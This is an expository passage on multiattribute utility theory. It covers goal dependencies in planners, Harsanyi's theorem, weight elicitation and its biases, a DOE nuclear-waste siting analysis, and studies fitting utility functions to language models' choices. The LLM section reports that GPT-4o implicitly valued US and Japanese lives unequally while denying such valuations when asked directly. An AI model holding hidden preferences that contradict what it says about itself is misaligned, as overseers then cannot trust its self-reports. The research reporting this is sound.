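Haddawy and Hanks assume in their planning model that separate goals are utility independent, because this lets a program estimate an upper limit on utility for each goal and combine the limits. They recognize that some goals matter only together. A truck that has to leave at 7 a.m. must be both loaded and fuelled, and doing only one achieves almost nothing. They therefore treat such conditions as parts of a single goal, "loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m.", which is worth 1 if both parts hold and 0 otherwise.

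They say that the multiplicative formula can't represent loading and fuelling as separate goals. This is true only if at least one of them is worth nothing alone. If fuel is worth nothing in an empty truck, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries on fuel when the truck is empty but not when it is loaded, so utility independence fails. If loading alone were worth 0.2 and fuelling alone 0.1, the formula would work with *k* = 35. For attributes that are all worthless unless the others are above their minimum, Abbas instead multiplies their utilities.

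A single goal can also be partly achieved. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of placing block B on a red block. Having B on a red block is worth 1, having it on a block of another colour is worth 0.7, and having a red block with nothing on it is worth 0. The planner needs a utility for each of these results, but it can still treat the goal as independent of other goals.

Redefining an attribute sometimes removes the dependence. Suppose a customer wants 100 tons of tomatoes and has no use for more. If the attributes are the tons delivered in each hour, they are not additively independent, because a delivery at 7 p.m. is valuable if nothing has arrived yet and worthless if 100 tons have. Haddawy and Hanks instead count only the first 100 tons delivered. Each counted ton can then have the same value whatever came before it, so the utilities of the hourly amounts can be added.

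Two goals can be hard to achieve together even when neither affects the value of the other. Haddawy and Hanks describe a truck that should be clean and at the depot by noon. The only road is muddy and the depot has nowhere to wash the truck, so there may be no plan that achieves both goals. But cleanliness may be worth just as much at the depot as anywhere else. The mud affects which outcomes are possible, so it belongs in the planner's model of actions, not in the utility function. The same is true of the rover's shared journey, which changed the cost of achieving the goals but not their utilities.

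### Planning with dependent goals

NASA's rovers illustrate both complements and substitutes. Estlin and Gaines (2002), in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals*, consider a team of rovers that choose new observations as data comes in. In one example with seven goals, three are spectrometer readings of the same type of rock, worth 10 each. One reading is enough, so the planner subtracts a little when it achieves more than one. The other four goals are observations of a single area, worth 12, 15, 10 and 12. Each is useful separately, but the planner adds a large bonus for achieving all four because together they give a much fuller picture.

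Estlin and Gaines's system lets the user list a reward for any goal or combination of goals. The user can change the list for each new problem without rewriting the planner's model of what rovers can do, which is useful because what scientists want to know next depends on what they have just found. In simulated rover problems, Estlin and Gaines found that accounting for these combinations gave significantly better plans than treating the goals as independent.

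*Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies* (Do, Benton and colleagues, 2007) added dependencies between the values of goals to planning with action costs. *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, 2012) describes two types that the model covers. With mutual dependence, a set of goals is worth more or less than the sum of its parts. For example, a left shoe and a right shoe are worth much more together than separately, while two cars are worth less than twice as much as one. With conditional dependence, the value of one goal depends on whether another has been achieved. For example, a hotel reservation in Hawaii is useful only to someone who has a ticket there.

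Their model, called generalized additive independence, divides the goals into groups that may overlap. Each group has a table of utilities for all the combinations of its goals, and the overall utility is the sum of the entries that apply:

*u*(*S*) = *f*₁(*S* ∩ *G*₁) + … + *f*ₘ(*S* ∩ *G*ₘ),

where *S* is the set of goals that the plan achieves, *G*₁ to *G*ₘ are the groups, and *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are their tables. If every group has one goal, this is the ordinary additive formula. If one group contains everything, it can represent any utility function. The useful cases are in between. For ten goals that interact only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, nine tables with four entries each replace one table with 1,024 entries. And unlike the multiplicative formula, the model allows some pairs to be complements and others to be substitutes.

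Dependent utilities make it harder to choose goals because adding a goal can change the value of those already chosen. For the rover with 10 units of energy and separate trips, the best choice was B and C, worth 7 and 6. If B and C are samples of the same type of rock, they might be worth only 9 together, and the rover should then choose A, which is worth 10. The knapsack method of adding one goal at a time would still select B and C, because it counts C as worth 6 even when the rover has already chosen B.

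Do and colleagues built two planners. iPUD translates the problem into an integer program and can find the best plan up to a fixed length, though a longer plan might be better. SPUDS searches forward through possible actions, guided by estimates of cost and utility. The researchers found that iPUD handled dependencies more easily, but SPUDS worked much better on large problems.

A third method, from Russell and Holden's *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework* (2010), expresses the problem as logical conditions. A plan must satisfy some of them and incurs a penalty for violating any of the others. For each group of goals, the penalty is the highest utility the group could provide minus the utility it does provide. For the utilities in the second row of the truck's table, the penalty is 0 for both deliveries, 0.8 for medicine alone, 0.9 for food alone and 1 for neither.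 Minimizing the sum of these penalties and the cost of actions gives the plan with the highest net benefit among plans up to a fixed length.

This program solved two to three times as many cases as iPUD in some types of problem, and did worse by a smaller margin in others. Russell and Holden didn't have the commercial solver that iPUD used, so they rebuilt iPUD with a free one. Their results therefore compare the two translations on particular solvers, and the original iPUD might have done better.

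### Harsanyi's theorem applied to goals

There is also an argument that the utilities of goals must always add up, based on Harsanyi's theorem, which the last section applied to rival theories of value. Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955 as a result about society. If the preferences of society and of each member satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a possible constant.

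We can apply the theorem to goals by replacing each member with a goal whose utility function is 1 if the goal is met and 0 if it is missed. A goal's expected utility is then its chance of success, so the condition requires an agent to be indifferent between any two plans that give every goal the same chance.

The proof is short if every combination of goals is possible. Let the utility of meeting no goals be 0. Take any set of goals *S* and another goal *g*, and compare two fair coin flips. One meets all of *S* and also *g*, or else nothing. The other meets only *S*, or else only *g*. Every goal in *S* has a 50 percent chance in both, and so does *g*, so the agent must be indifferent. It follows that

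½ *u*(*S* and *g*) + ½ × 0 = ½ *u*(*S*) + ½ *u*(*g*),

and therefore *u*(*S* and *g*) = *u*(*S*) + *u*(*g*). Adding the goals one at a time shows that the utility of any set is the sum of the utilities of its members. If the agent prefers each goal met, the weights are positive.

When *S* contains just one goal, the two coin flips are plans X and Y. The theorem therefore requires the dispatcher to be indifferent between them, which is unreasonable if the medicine works badly without food. Each delivery has the same chance under both plans, but the dispatcher wanted the deliveries so that the children would be treated effectively. Plan X gives them a 50 percent chance of effective treatment, and plan Y gives them almost none.

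Someone who accepts the theorem can reply that the list of goals was incomplete. In the second row of the table, the dispatcher could add "both deliveries arrive" as a third goal and give the three goals weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. In the third row, the extra goal could be "at least one delivery arrives". Weights of 0.4 for the medicine, 0.2 for the food and 0.4 for the extra goal then give 0.8 for medicine alone, 0.6 for food alone and 1 for both. With the longer lists, X and Y no longer give every goal the same chance, so the condition does not require indifference. (The short proof no longer applies, because some combinations of these goals are impossible, but the utility function is still a weighted sum.)

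This reply is convincing when the extra goal is something the dispatcher wants, such as effective treatment, but less so when the deliveries serve unrelated purposes and the dispatcher prefers Y only to avoid complete failure. In that case, "at least one delivery arrives" would express an attitude to risk, not a further benefit to anyone. A dispatcher who allows such goals can make almost any pattern of preferences fit a weighted sum, much as redescribing the outcomes can justify almost any choice in Allais's problem.

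Without the addition, the condition rules out this caution, and it is hard to see why an agent should accept that. In Harsanyi's original setting, each member of society has a life that can go well or badly, so there is some reason to defer to the members when they are all indifferent. Even there, critics object that a society may care that X treats two people equally while Y always leaves one worse off than the other. A goal has no welfare of its own, so if the agent prefers a plan that can't fail completely, the fact that each goal has the same chance under both plans gives it little reason to change its mind.

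## Where the weights come from

The formulas for combining attributes need a constant *k*ᵢ for each attribute, called a weight when the formula is a sum. The theory doesn't supply these values, so an analyst has to work them out from someone's judgments or choices. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Sicherman, 1975) describes putting numbers on preferences as the weakest link in decision analysis.

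### Importance depends on the range

Suppose the manager of a truck fleet says safety matters more than cost. An analyst can't use this statement without knowing how much safety and how much money are at stake. Nearly everyone would pay a small sum to prevent a death but not a fortune to prevent a scratched bumper.

The fleets on offer would have between 2 and 10 serious accidents a year and would cost between 100,000 and 500,000 a year. The manager would pay 100,000 to prevent one accident, however many there are and whatever the fleet costs. Going from 10 accidents to 2 is therefore worth 800,000, and going from the highest cost to the lowest is worth 400,000. Each weight is proportional to the value of going from worst to best, so accidents get a weight of 2/3 and cost gets 1/3.

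If the most dangerous fleets go off the market, the range of accidents shrinks and the weights have to change:

| Range of accidents | Worth of going from worst to best | Weight on accidents | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 2 | 800,000 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 to 2 | 400,000 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 to 2 | 200,000 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The manager would pay the same to prevent an accident in every row. Yet safety matters twice as much as cost in the top row, equally in the middle row and half as much in the bottom row. In general, if each attribute's utility rises in a straight line,

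weight on accidents / weight on cost = tradeoff rate × range of accidents / range of cost.

Keeping the old weights after the range has changed can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose fleet P has 4 accidents and costs 250,000, while fleet Q has 3 accidents and costs 400,000. Q prevents one accident for an extra 150,000, which is more than the manager would pay. When accidents range from 2 to 6, the correct weights of 1/2 each give P a score of 0.56 and Q a score of 0.50. The old weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give P 0.54 and Q 0.58, because over the shorter range they imply that preventing an accident is worth 200,000.

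Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, found this problem at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consulting firms, where a planning committee had weighted twelve attributes of company policy in 1972 without explicitly considering their ranges. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms, later redid the work. They halved the range for the staff's formal training, from 1–3 degrees per person to 1.5–2.5, because the company could not exist in anything like its present form near the old extremes. A narrower range should normally lower an attribute's weight, but formal training went from only 0.075 of the total weight in 1972 to the second-largest of ten constants in the new analysis. The formula and the list of attributes had also changed, so the ranges may explain only part of this rise.

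Halving a range does not always halve the value of moving from the bottom of the range to the top. Nair was indifferent between retained earnings of 2 percent of the company's fees and a fair coin flip between 0 and 8 percent. On a scale where 0 percent had a utility of 0 and 8 percent had a utility of 1, 4 percent had a utility of 0.75 for him. Cutting the range from 0–8 to 0–4 percent would therefore reduce the value of moving from bottom to top by only a quarter.

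### Swing weighting

Now suppose the fleets also differ in average delivery time. The three ranges are as follows:

| Attribute | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents a year | 10 | 2 |
| Yearly cost | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Average delivery time | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |

In swing weighting, the manager imagines a fleet that is worst on every attribute and picks the one they would most want to raise to its best level. The manager picks accidents, and the analyst gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points. The manager then rates the other swings against it. Cutting the cost from 500,000 to 100,000 seems half as good and gets 50 points, and cutting the delivery time from 90 minutes to 30 gets 25. Dividing each score by the total of 175 gives weights of 0.57 for accidents, 0.29 for cost and 0.14 for delivery time.

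The analyst can check these weights by turning them back into tradeoff rates. The cost swing of 400,000 has 50 points, so each point is worth 8,000. Eight fewer accidents are worth 800,000, or 100,000 each, and an hour off the delivery time is worth 200,000, or about 3,300 a minute. If the manager wouldn't pay 33,000 a year for deliveries that arrive ten minutes sooner, then 25 points is too many for delivery time.

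### Tradeoff questions

Points have no clear meaning outside the exercise, so an analyst may prefer to ask about specific fleets. To compare accidents with cost, the analyst describes two fleets with the same delivery time. The first has 10 accidents and costs 100,000. The second costs 500,000, and the analyst asks the manager how few accidents it must have to be as good as the first. The manager answers 6.

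Going from 10 accidents to 6 covers half the range, so it has half the utility of the full swing. This partial swing is as good as the full swing on cost, and therefore

*k*(cost) = 0.5 × *k*(accidents).

The analyst then asks how few accidents would make up for a delivery time of 90 minutes instead of 30. The manager answers 8, which covers a quarter of the accident range, so *k*(time) = 0.25 × *k*(accidents). These ratios match the ones from swing weighting.

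Two questions are enough to set the weights for three attributes, so a third can check the answers. The first two answers imply that the swing on time is worth half the swing on cost. The manager should therefore be indifferent between a fleet that costs 500,000 and delivers in 30 minutes and one that costs 300,000 and delivers in 90, if both have the same number of accidents. If the manager says instead that the slower fleet would be equally good at 400,000, that implies the swing on time is worth only a quarter of the swing on cost, and at least one of the three answers has to change.

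Nair answered nine questions of this kind for ten attributes. In one, he judged that retained earnings of 3 percent with the worst retirement plan were as good as no retained earnings with the best plan. Retained earnings of 3 percent had a utility of 0.66, so the constant for the retirement plan was 0.66 times that for retained earnings. The other attributes could stay at any fixed levels because Nair's preferences met preferential independence.

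### Indifference lotteries

Swing weighting and these tradeoff questions give only the ratios between the constants. If the utility function is a sum, the constants have to add up to 1, so the ratios determine all of them. The multiplicative formula also requires their actual sizes, which an analyst can find by applying the standard gamble to a whole option.

The manager compares a sure fleet, which has 2 accidents but is worst on cost and time, with a lottery. The lottery gives a fleet that is best on everything with probability *p*, and otherwise a fleet that is worst on everything. The sure fleet has a utility of *k*(accidents) and the lottery has an expected utility of *p*, so the manager is indifferent when *p* equals *k*(accidents).

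If the manager is indifferent at 57 percent, the three constants are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. They add up to 1, so the additive formula applies. If the manager is indifferent at 70 percent, the ratios make the constants 0.7, 0.35 and 0.175, which add up to 1.225. The attributes are then substitutes, and solving

1 + *k* = (1 + 0.7*k*)(1 + 0.35*k*)(1 + 0.175*k*)

gives a *k* of about −0.56.

A second lottery can test this result. For a fleet that is best on accidents and cost but worst on time, the formula gives a utility of 0.7 + 0.35 − 0.56 × 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.91, so the manager should be indifferent between this fleet and a 91 percent chance of the best one. If the manager would accept an 80 percent chance instead, either an earlier answer has to be revised or the formula doesn't fit.

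Keeney and Sicherman say it is common to find the largest constant with a lottery and the others with tradeoff questions. They point out that people find the extreme attribute levels in both kinds of question hard to evaluate, and that the lottery has the further difficulty of changing every attribute at once. Their computer program therefore accepts comparisons between less extreme options. It also calculates the indifference curves that the answers imply, so that people can check whether they agree with the curves.

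The period an attribute covers can affect its constant. In his lottery, Nair was indifferent at a probability of 75 percent when the attributes described a single year, but at 67 percent when they described averages over three years. A company with high retained earnings can recover the next year from one bad year on other attributes, but waiting three years is harder. Keeney recalculated the utility function for several other probabilities, and Nair kept 67 percent after seeing the implications of each. His ten constants added up to 4.505, far above the total of 1 that a simple weighted sum requires.

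### Weights that don't respond to ranges

People often base weights on a general idea of importance and barely adjust them to the ranges. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber tested this in 1993 by varying an attribute's range and comparing the weights people gave it. The weights changed less than the theory requires. A fleet manager who made this mistake might give safety two-thirds of the weight whether accidents range from 2 to 10 or from 2 to 6, without noticing that each accident counts twice as much with the narrower range.

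In 1995, Gregory Fischer compared how much people's weights changed with the range of an attribute under three ways of asking for them. Direct ratings of importance changed least, swing weights changed more, and weights from tradeoff questions changed most. This makes sense because someone can rate the importance of safety without looking at the range. Swing weighting mentions both ends of the range, but the person can still answer with a habitual number. In a tradeoff question, the answer is a level of an attribute, such as 6 accidents.

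### Weights that grow when an attribute is split

How finely an analyst divides the attributes can also affect the weights. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight objectives that appeared either as a single attribute or as several more detailed ones. The detailed attributes together received more weight than the single attribute they replaced, although they covered the same objective.

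If the fleet manager splits accidents into those in towns and those on open roads, the two weights should add up to the old weight for accidents. But someone who spreads weight evenly over the items on a list would give accidents one-third of the total when the list has three items, and half after the split adds a fourth. Few people are likely to be this mechanical, but even a weak tendency towards equal weights would produce the bias. An analyst can guard against it by asking for the weight of the whole as well as the weights of its parts, and pointing out any difference between the whole and the sum of the parts.

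Weights are supposed to prevent the double counting that can distort a simple count of wins, but they can work only if people give each part less weight when an attribute is split.

### Choosing and matching

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic found in 1988 that people's tradeoffs also depend on the task they face. One of their problems described two programmes for reducing traffic casualties in Israel:

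| Programme | Casualties a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people had to choose between the programmes, 67 percent chose X, which prevents 70 more casualties for an extra $43 million. Those who chose it were willing to pay about $614,000 for each additional casualty prevented.

Other people saw the same table with one number missing and had to fill it in to make the two programmes equally good. Someone who says X should cost $40 million thinks X is not worth $55 million, so they should prefer Y at the original prices. Only 4 percent of this group gave answers that favoured X.

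Tversky and colleagues suggested that the gap arises because people asked to choose tend to pick the option that is better on the more prominent attribute, here casualties. Filling in a number makes people think about how much of one attribute offsets the other, so the prominent attribute has less influence. The experiment does not show which task reveals people's real preferences, or whether they had a settled tradeoff before anyone asked.

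Tradeoff questions make people pay attention to ranges, but they are a matching task, so people may give safety less weight when answering them than when choosing between options. An analyst who uses them should also ask for some direct choices and compare the two sets of answers.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes an early study in which Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem worked out utility functions for 20 US Air Force pilots, covering how safe it is to land under different conditions. The attributes were cloud height, from 100 to 5,000 feet, visibility, from a quarter of a mile to 5 miles, and remaining fuel, from 15 to 250 gallons. Each pilot then chose the safer situation in each of 40 pairs, and Yntema and Klem compared these choices with those the pilot's utility function implied. They concluded that the results were satisfactory. The pilots had a lot of experience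 landing aircraft, so the results may well be worse for people making unfamiliar decisions.

### Keeney's list of mistakes

In 2002, Keeney published a list of twelve common mistakes in making tradeoffs. Four of them concern preparation:

- not understanding the decision
- having no measures for the consequences
- using inadequate measures
- not knowing what the measures represent.

For instance, a manager who doesn't know whether "serious accidents" include broken bones can't say what preventing one is worth.

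Five more concern the basis of the tradeoff:

- comparing means, such as the number of safety inspections, instead of the ends they serve
- not asking what one would be willing to swap
- trying to calculate a "correct" tradeoff
- ignoring the range of consequences
- ignoring what one starts with.

The other three are making deliberately conservative tradeoffs, using screening rules in place of value judgments, and failing to check for consistency. A manager who doubles the value of preventing an accident "to be safe" will overpay for safer trucks and have less to spend on everything else. A screening rule can hide a tradeoff completely. If the manager rejects every fleet with more than 6 accidents, a fleet with 7 can't be chosen, however much money it saves.

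The experiments tested only some of the remedies for these mistakes. Fischer's results support asking about specific swaps, which also makes people more sensitive to ranges. Because choosing and matching produce different answers, a consistency check should use more than one kind of question. Answers to similar questions can agree and still share a bias. Much of the rest of Keeney's advice is based on experience and logic. That is enough for some of it, such as the point that a person can't value a measure without understanding it.

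### Exchange rates inferred from choices

An analyst can also avoid asking for weights and infer them from choices. People don't always choose the same way when they see the same pair twice, so the analyst needs a model that allows for variation. A random-utility model assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next. In a version named after Thurstone, the psychologist who asked about hats and shoes, the utility of outcome *x* has a normal distribution with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

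Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the two means are equal, the model predicts that each outcome wins half the time. If the mean for *x* is higher by exactly the amount under the division sign, *x* wins 84 percent of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predictions fit the observed choices as closely as possible.

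Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent, and had each model choose the outcome it preferred in each of many pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times. The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

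Utilities that fit choices between sure outcomes well may not fit choices between lotteries, because the gap between two mean utilities reflects how reliably one outcome is chosen over the other. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also fitted utilities to lotteries, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The differences were smaller in larger models.

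To find exchange rates, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities of each good:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the quantity and each good has its own *a* and *b*. Two quantities are equivalent if their curves give them the same utility. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that about 10 lives in the United States were equivalent to one life in Japan. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when someone asks it directly.

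Exchange rates calculated this way are very sensitive to small errors. If two goods both have *a* = 0.5 and their values of *b* differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10 to 1. If the difference in *b* is too high or too low by 0.35, the true rate is about 5 to 1 or 20 to 1. The fitted utilities run from roughly −3 to 3, so an error of 0.35 would hardly affect the ranking of very different outcomes.

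The question is also ambiguous. It asks which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer. If one option says that some people in Japan are saved and the other says the same of people in the United States, the question doesn't specify that the other group dies. The answer might therefore reflect which news the model prefers rather than which group it would rescue.

### Whether the inferred preferences are stable

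Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version changed when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation, reworded the request, relabelled the options or placed the questions among unrelated software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But the exchange rate between two similar outcomes can still change a lot when the correlation across many different outcomes is high.

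Some models always picked the option labelled "A", or always "B", when two outcomes were close. Mazeika and colleagues took this as indifference and averaged the results from both orders, which made the utilities fit better. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, instead allowed a model to say it was indifferent, and report that the main findings they re-examined did not hold up. They also gave five models survey questions, and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed the models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

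Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task itself. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which either answered a plain question or chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes across categories stayed much the same. But exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47, so a rate of 10 to 1 in one context might be about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1 in another.

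A writer may give different answers in a video script and a news article without any change in values. Similarly, the results from Trhlik and colleagues may show a change in how the model interprets the task, not in its preferences. Their tasks do not tell the model to play a character, though the video script does require it to speak as the user. Even under this interpretation, predicting what a model will do in a given task still requires utilities measured in that task.

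Choosing an outcome is also different from working towards it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time in answers to open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether seven models did better work when it would lead to an outcome they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake rated the models' essays, grant proposals, translations and other work. The work was no better for high-utility outcomes than for low-utility ones.

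Some programs use language models to estimate a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for a certain flight. This could replace a long interview, but the answers have to be consistent enough for one utility function to fit them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. Even the best-fitting utility function left large inconsistencies across the experiments. When a fleet manager gives inconsistent answers, the analyst can ask which one to change. A language model can also revise its answers, but only the person whose preferences they describe can say whether the revision is right.

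## A full analysis: comparing sites for nuclear waste

In the mid-1980s, the US Department of Energy compared five places where the country might bury its most radioactive waste. For the comparison, four of the department's senior managers answered questions about tradeoffs among deaths, damage to historic places and billions of dollars. The Department of Energy (1986) published the estimates and calculations in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization for the First Radioactive-Waste Repository*.

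A 1982 law required the Department to nominate at least five sites, then recommend three of them to the President for characterization, a detailed study in which engineers dig shafts to the depth of the planned repository. The Department expected this to cost more than $500 million a site. Merkhofer and Keeney's own account of the analysis, *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1987), gives a figure of up to $1 billion.

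Three of the sites were in salt: Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is made of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and Hanford in Washington State lies on basalt, which is solidified lava.

### Sixteen measures

The Department's goals were matters of degree, such as causing as few deaths as possible, so it needed an attribute to measure each one. Two attributes covered health after the repository closed, one for the first 10,000 years and one for the next 90,000. Fourteen covered the roughly 80 years of building, filling and closing it:

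- eight counts of deaths, which separated workers from the public, radiation from other causes, and the repository from transport
- three scales for damage to scenery, historic places and wildlife
- one scale for disruption to nearby communities
- two costs, for the repository and for transport.

Deaths and costs have natural units, but the specialists had to construct the other scales. On the scenery scale, for example, 0 means no effect, 4 means one major effect and 6 means three major effects. The top level of the community scale represents 10,000 newcomers arriving in an area with 10,000 residents.

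For the period after closure, the Department measured releases of radioactive material instead of deaths, because nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat thousands of years from now. It expressed these releases as multiples of the limit set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA associated a release at this limit with about 10 premature cancer deaths over 10,000 years for every 1,000 tonnes of waste, or about 700 deaths for a repository holding 70,000 tonnes.

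Panels of technical specialists estimated what would happen at each site, and the four managers made the value judgments. Neither group saw the other's numbers until the analysts combined them, which made it harder for anyone to adjust an answer to favour a site.

### Hanford and Yucca Mountain after closure

The specialists listed events that could increase releases, such as an earthquake, a volcanic eruption or a badly sealed shaft, and estimated the probability of each at each site. They scored the releases that would follow on a scale from 0 to 10, where each two-point increase meant a tenfold reduction in releases. They voted by secret ballot, discussed the results and agreed on a high, a low and a base-case score. When they repeated the exercise two weeks later, the scores changed only slightly.

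At Hanford, the most likely scenario by far was that conditions would be as expected. It had a probability of 0.962 and would release a thousandth of the EPA limit in the first 10,000 years. Unexpected features, such as an undetected fault, had a probability of 0.024 and would release a hundredth of the limit. The other scenarios add about 0.000045, so the expected release is

0.962 × 0.001 + 0.024 × 0.01 + 0.000045 ≈ 0.00125.

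For Yucca Mountain, the same calculation gives

0.981 × 0.0001 + 0.019 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00012.

An eruption at Yucca Mountain within 500 years of closure would release as much as the EPA limit allows, but the panel thought it far too unlikely to affect this average.

The managers' answers put utility almost on a straight line, so they agreed to treat it as exactly proportional to releases. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the releases in the two periods, as multiples of the EPA's 10,000-year limit, then

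*u*₁ = 100(1 − *y*₁) and *u*₂ = 100(1 − *y*₂/9).

No releases at all gives a utility of 100, and releasing the full limit every 10,000 years gives 0.

To weight the two periods, the managers compared two imaginary sites. One released ten times the limit in the first period and almost nothing later, while the other released almost nothing at first and a hundred times the limit later. Some arguments favoured each site, but after considerable discussion the managers treated them as equally bad. This implies weights of 0.526 and 0.474, and means that a release after year 10,000 counts a tenth as much as the same release before it.

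| | Hanford | Yucca Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected release, first 10,000 years | 0.00125 | 0.00012 |
| Expected release, next 90,000 years | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Utility, first period | 99.88 | 99.99 |
| Utility, second period | 99.63 | 99.96 |
| Weighted utility | 99.76 | 99.98 |

Davis Canyon and Richton Dome scored 99.99, and Deaf Smith County scored 99.98. The Department considered these differences too small to matter because it expected every site to stay far below the limit. The differences look larger when converted into deaths. If the EPA's figure of 700 deaths applies to both periods, the expected number over 100,000 years is about 24 at Hanford and 2 at Yucca Mountain.

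The analysts then tested whether the ranking depended on their assumptions. It stayed the same when they made disruptive events ten times as likely, used curved utility functions or shifted weight between the two periods. Strong aversion to risk made Yucca Mountain slightly less attractive because of the possible eruption.

The scores themselves were the most important uncertainty. Under expected conditions, Hanford's low score was 4 in both periods, which would give it a utility of about 89. But its high score was 10, and the Department of Energy estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that Hanford would release less than any of the salt sites.

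### Deaths, damage and cost before closure

These are the base-case estimates for the period before closure, with the eight counts of deaths and the two costs added together:

| Site | Worker deaths | Public deaths | Scenery (0–6) | Historic places (0–5) | Wildlife (0–5) | Communities (0–4) | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richton Dome | 31 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2 | 10.0 |
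| Deaf Smith | 33 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 10.6 |
| Davis Canyon | 32 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 11.6 |
| Yucca Mountain | 25 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 8.9 |
| Hanford | 56 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 14.4 |

Mining and traffic accidents, not radiation, account for most of the deaths at every site. The specialists gave each estimate a range that they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. For repository costs, the range extended 35 percent above and below the estimate.

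In structured interviews, the analysts checked which independence conditions fitted the managers' values, and concluded that a weighted sum was appropriate. They wrote it as

*u* = 121 − (*K*₁*C*₁ + … + *K*₁₄*C*₁₄)/200,

where *C*ᵢ is the size of an impact and *K*ᵢ is the repository cost, in millions of dollars, that the managers considered as bad as one unit of it. Each *K*ᵢ is therefore a tradeoff rate, which is easier to interpret than a weight on a scale from 0 to 1. Deaths and dollars entered the sum in straight lines, so the fortieth death at a site counted as much as the first.

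Every $200 million of repository cost lowers the utility by one point. Hanford's repository would cost $5.4 billion more than Yucca Mountain's, which lowers its utility by 27 points. Hanford would also cause more than 30 additional deaths. If each death is valued at, say, $5 million, the additional deaths lower the utility by less than one point. They would lower it as much as the extra cost does only if each death were valued at well over $150 million.

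### Which goals drove the ranking

The Department also ranked the sites on separate groups of goals:

| Goals counted | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health before closure | Richton | Deaf Smith | Davis | Yucca | Hanford |
| Environment and communities | Hanford | Yucca | Deaf Smith | Richton | Davis |
| Cost | Yucca | Richton | Deaf Smith | Davis | Hanford |
| Everything before closure except cost | Hanford | Yucca | Deaf Smith | Richton | Davis |
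| Everything before closure | Yucca | Richton | Deaf Smith | Davis | Hanford |
| Everything, before and after closure | Yucca | Richton | Deaf Smith | Davis | Hanford |

The overall ranking is the same as the ranking on cost alone. Costs still dominated when the analysts used high or low estimates instead of the base-case ones. Without costs, the ranking matches the one for environment and communities, so health didn't determine the order with or without costs.

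Hanford ranks first when costs are left out, although it would cause over 30 more deaths than Yucca Mountain. The managers' tradeoffs must therefore have given more weight to Hanford's advantages in scenery, historic places and community life than to those deaths. The managers set the tradeoffs before seeing the estimates, so they may never have considered that exchange directly. Keeney recommends that people check what their answers imply for specific options, and doing so would have shown the managers this exchange.

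The health ranking also shows that the managers didn't count all deaths equally. Davis Canyon ranks above Yucca Mountain on health even though it has more total deaths. Yucca Mountain has fewer deaths among workers, but more among the public and more from radiation. If the managers distinguished only between workers and the public, they must have counted a public death as well over twice as bad as a worker's.

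Federal guidelines required the Department to give "primary significance" to safety after closure, but this hardly affected the result because the five sites scored almost the same on it. On a scale from 0 (the legal limit for releases) to 100 (no releases), all five were within a quarter of a point of each other near the top. Even if safety after closure had nine-tenths of the total weight and everything before closure had one-tenth, the difference between Hanford and Yucca Mountain after closure would contribute about 0.2 points, while the difference in repository cost would contribute 2.7.

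### The sites the Department chose

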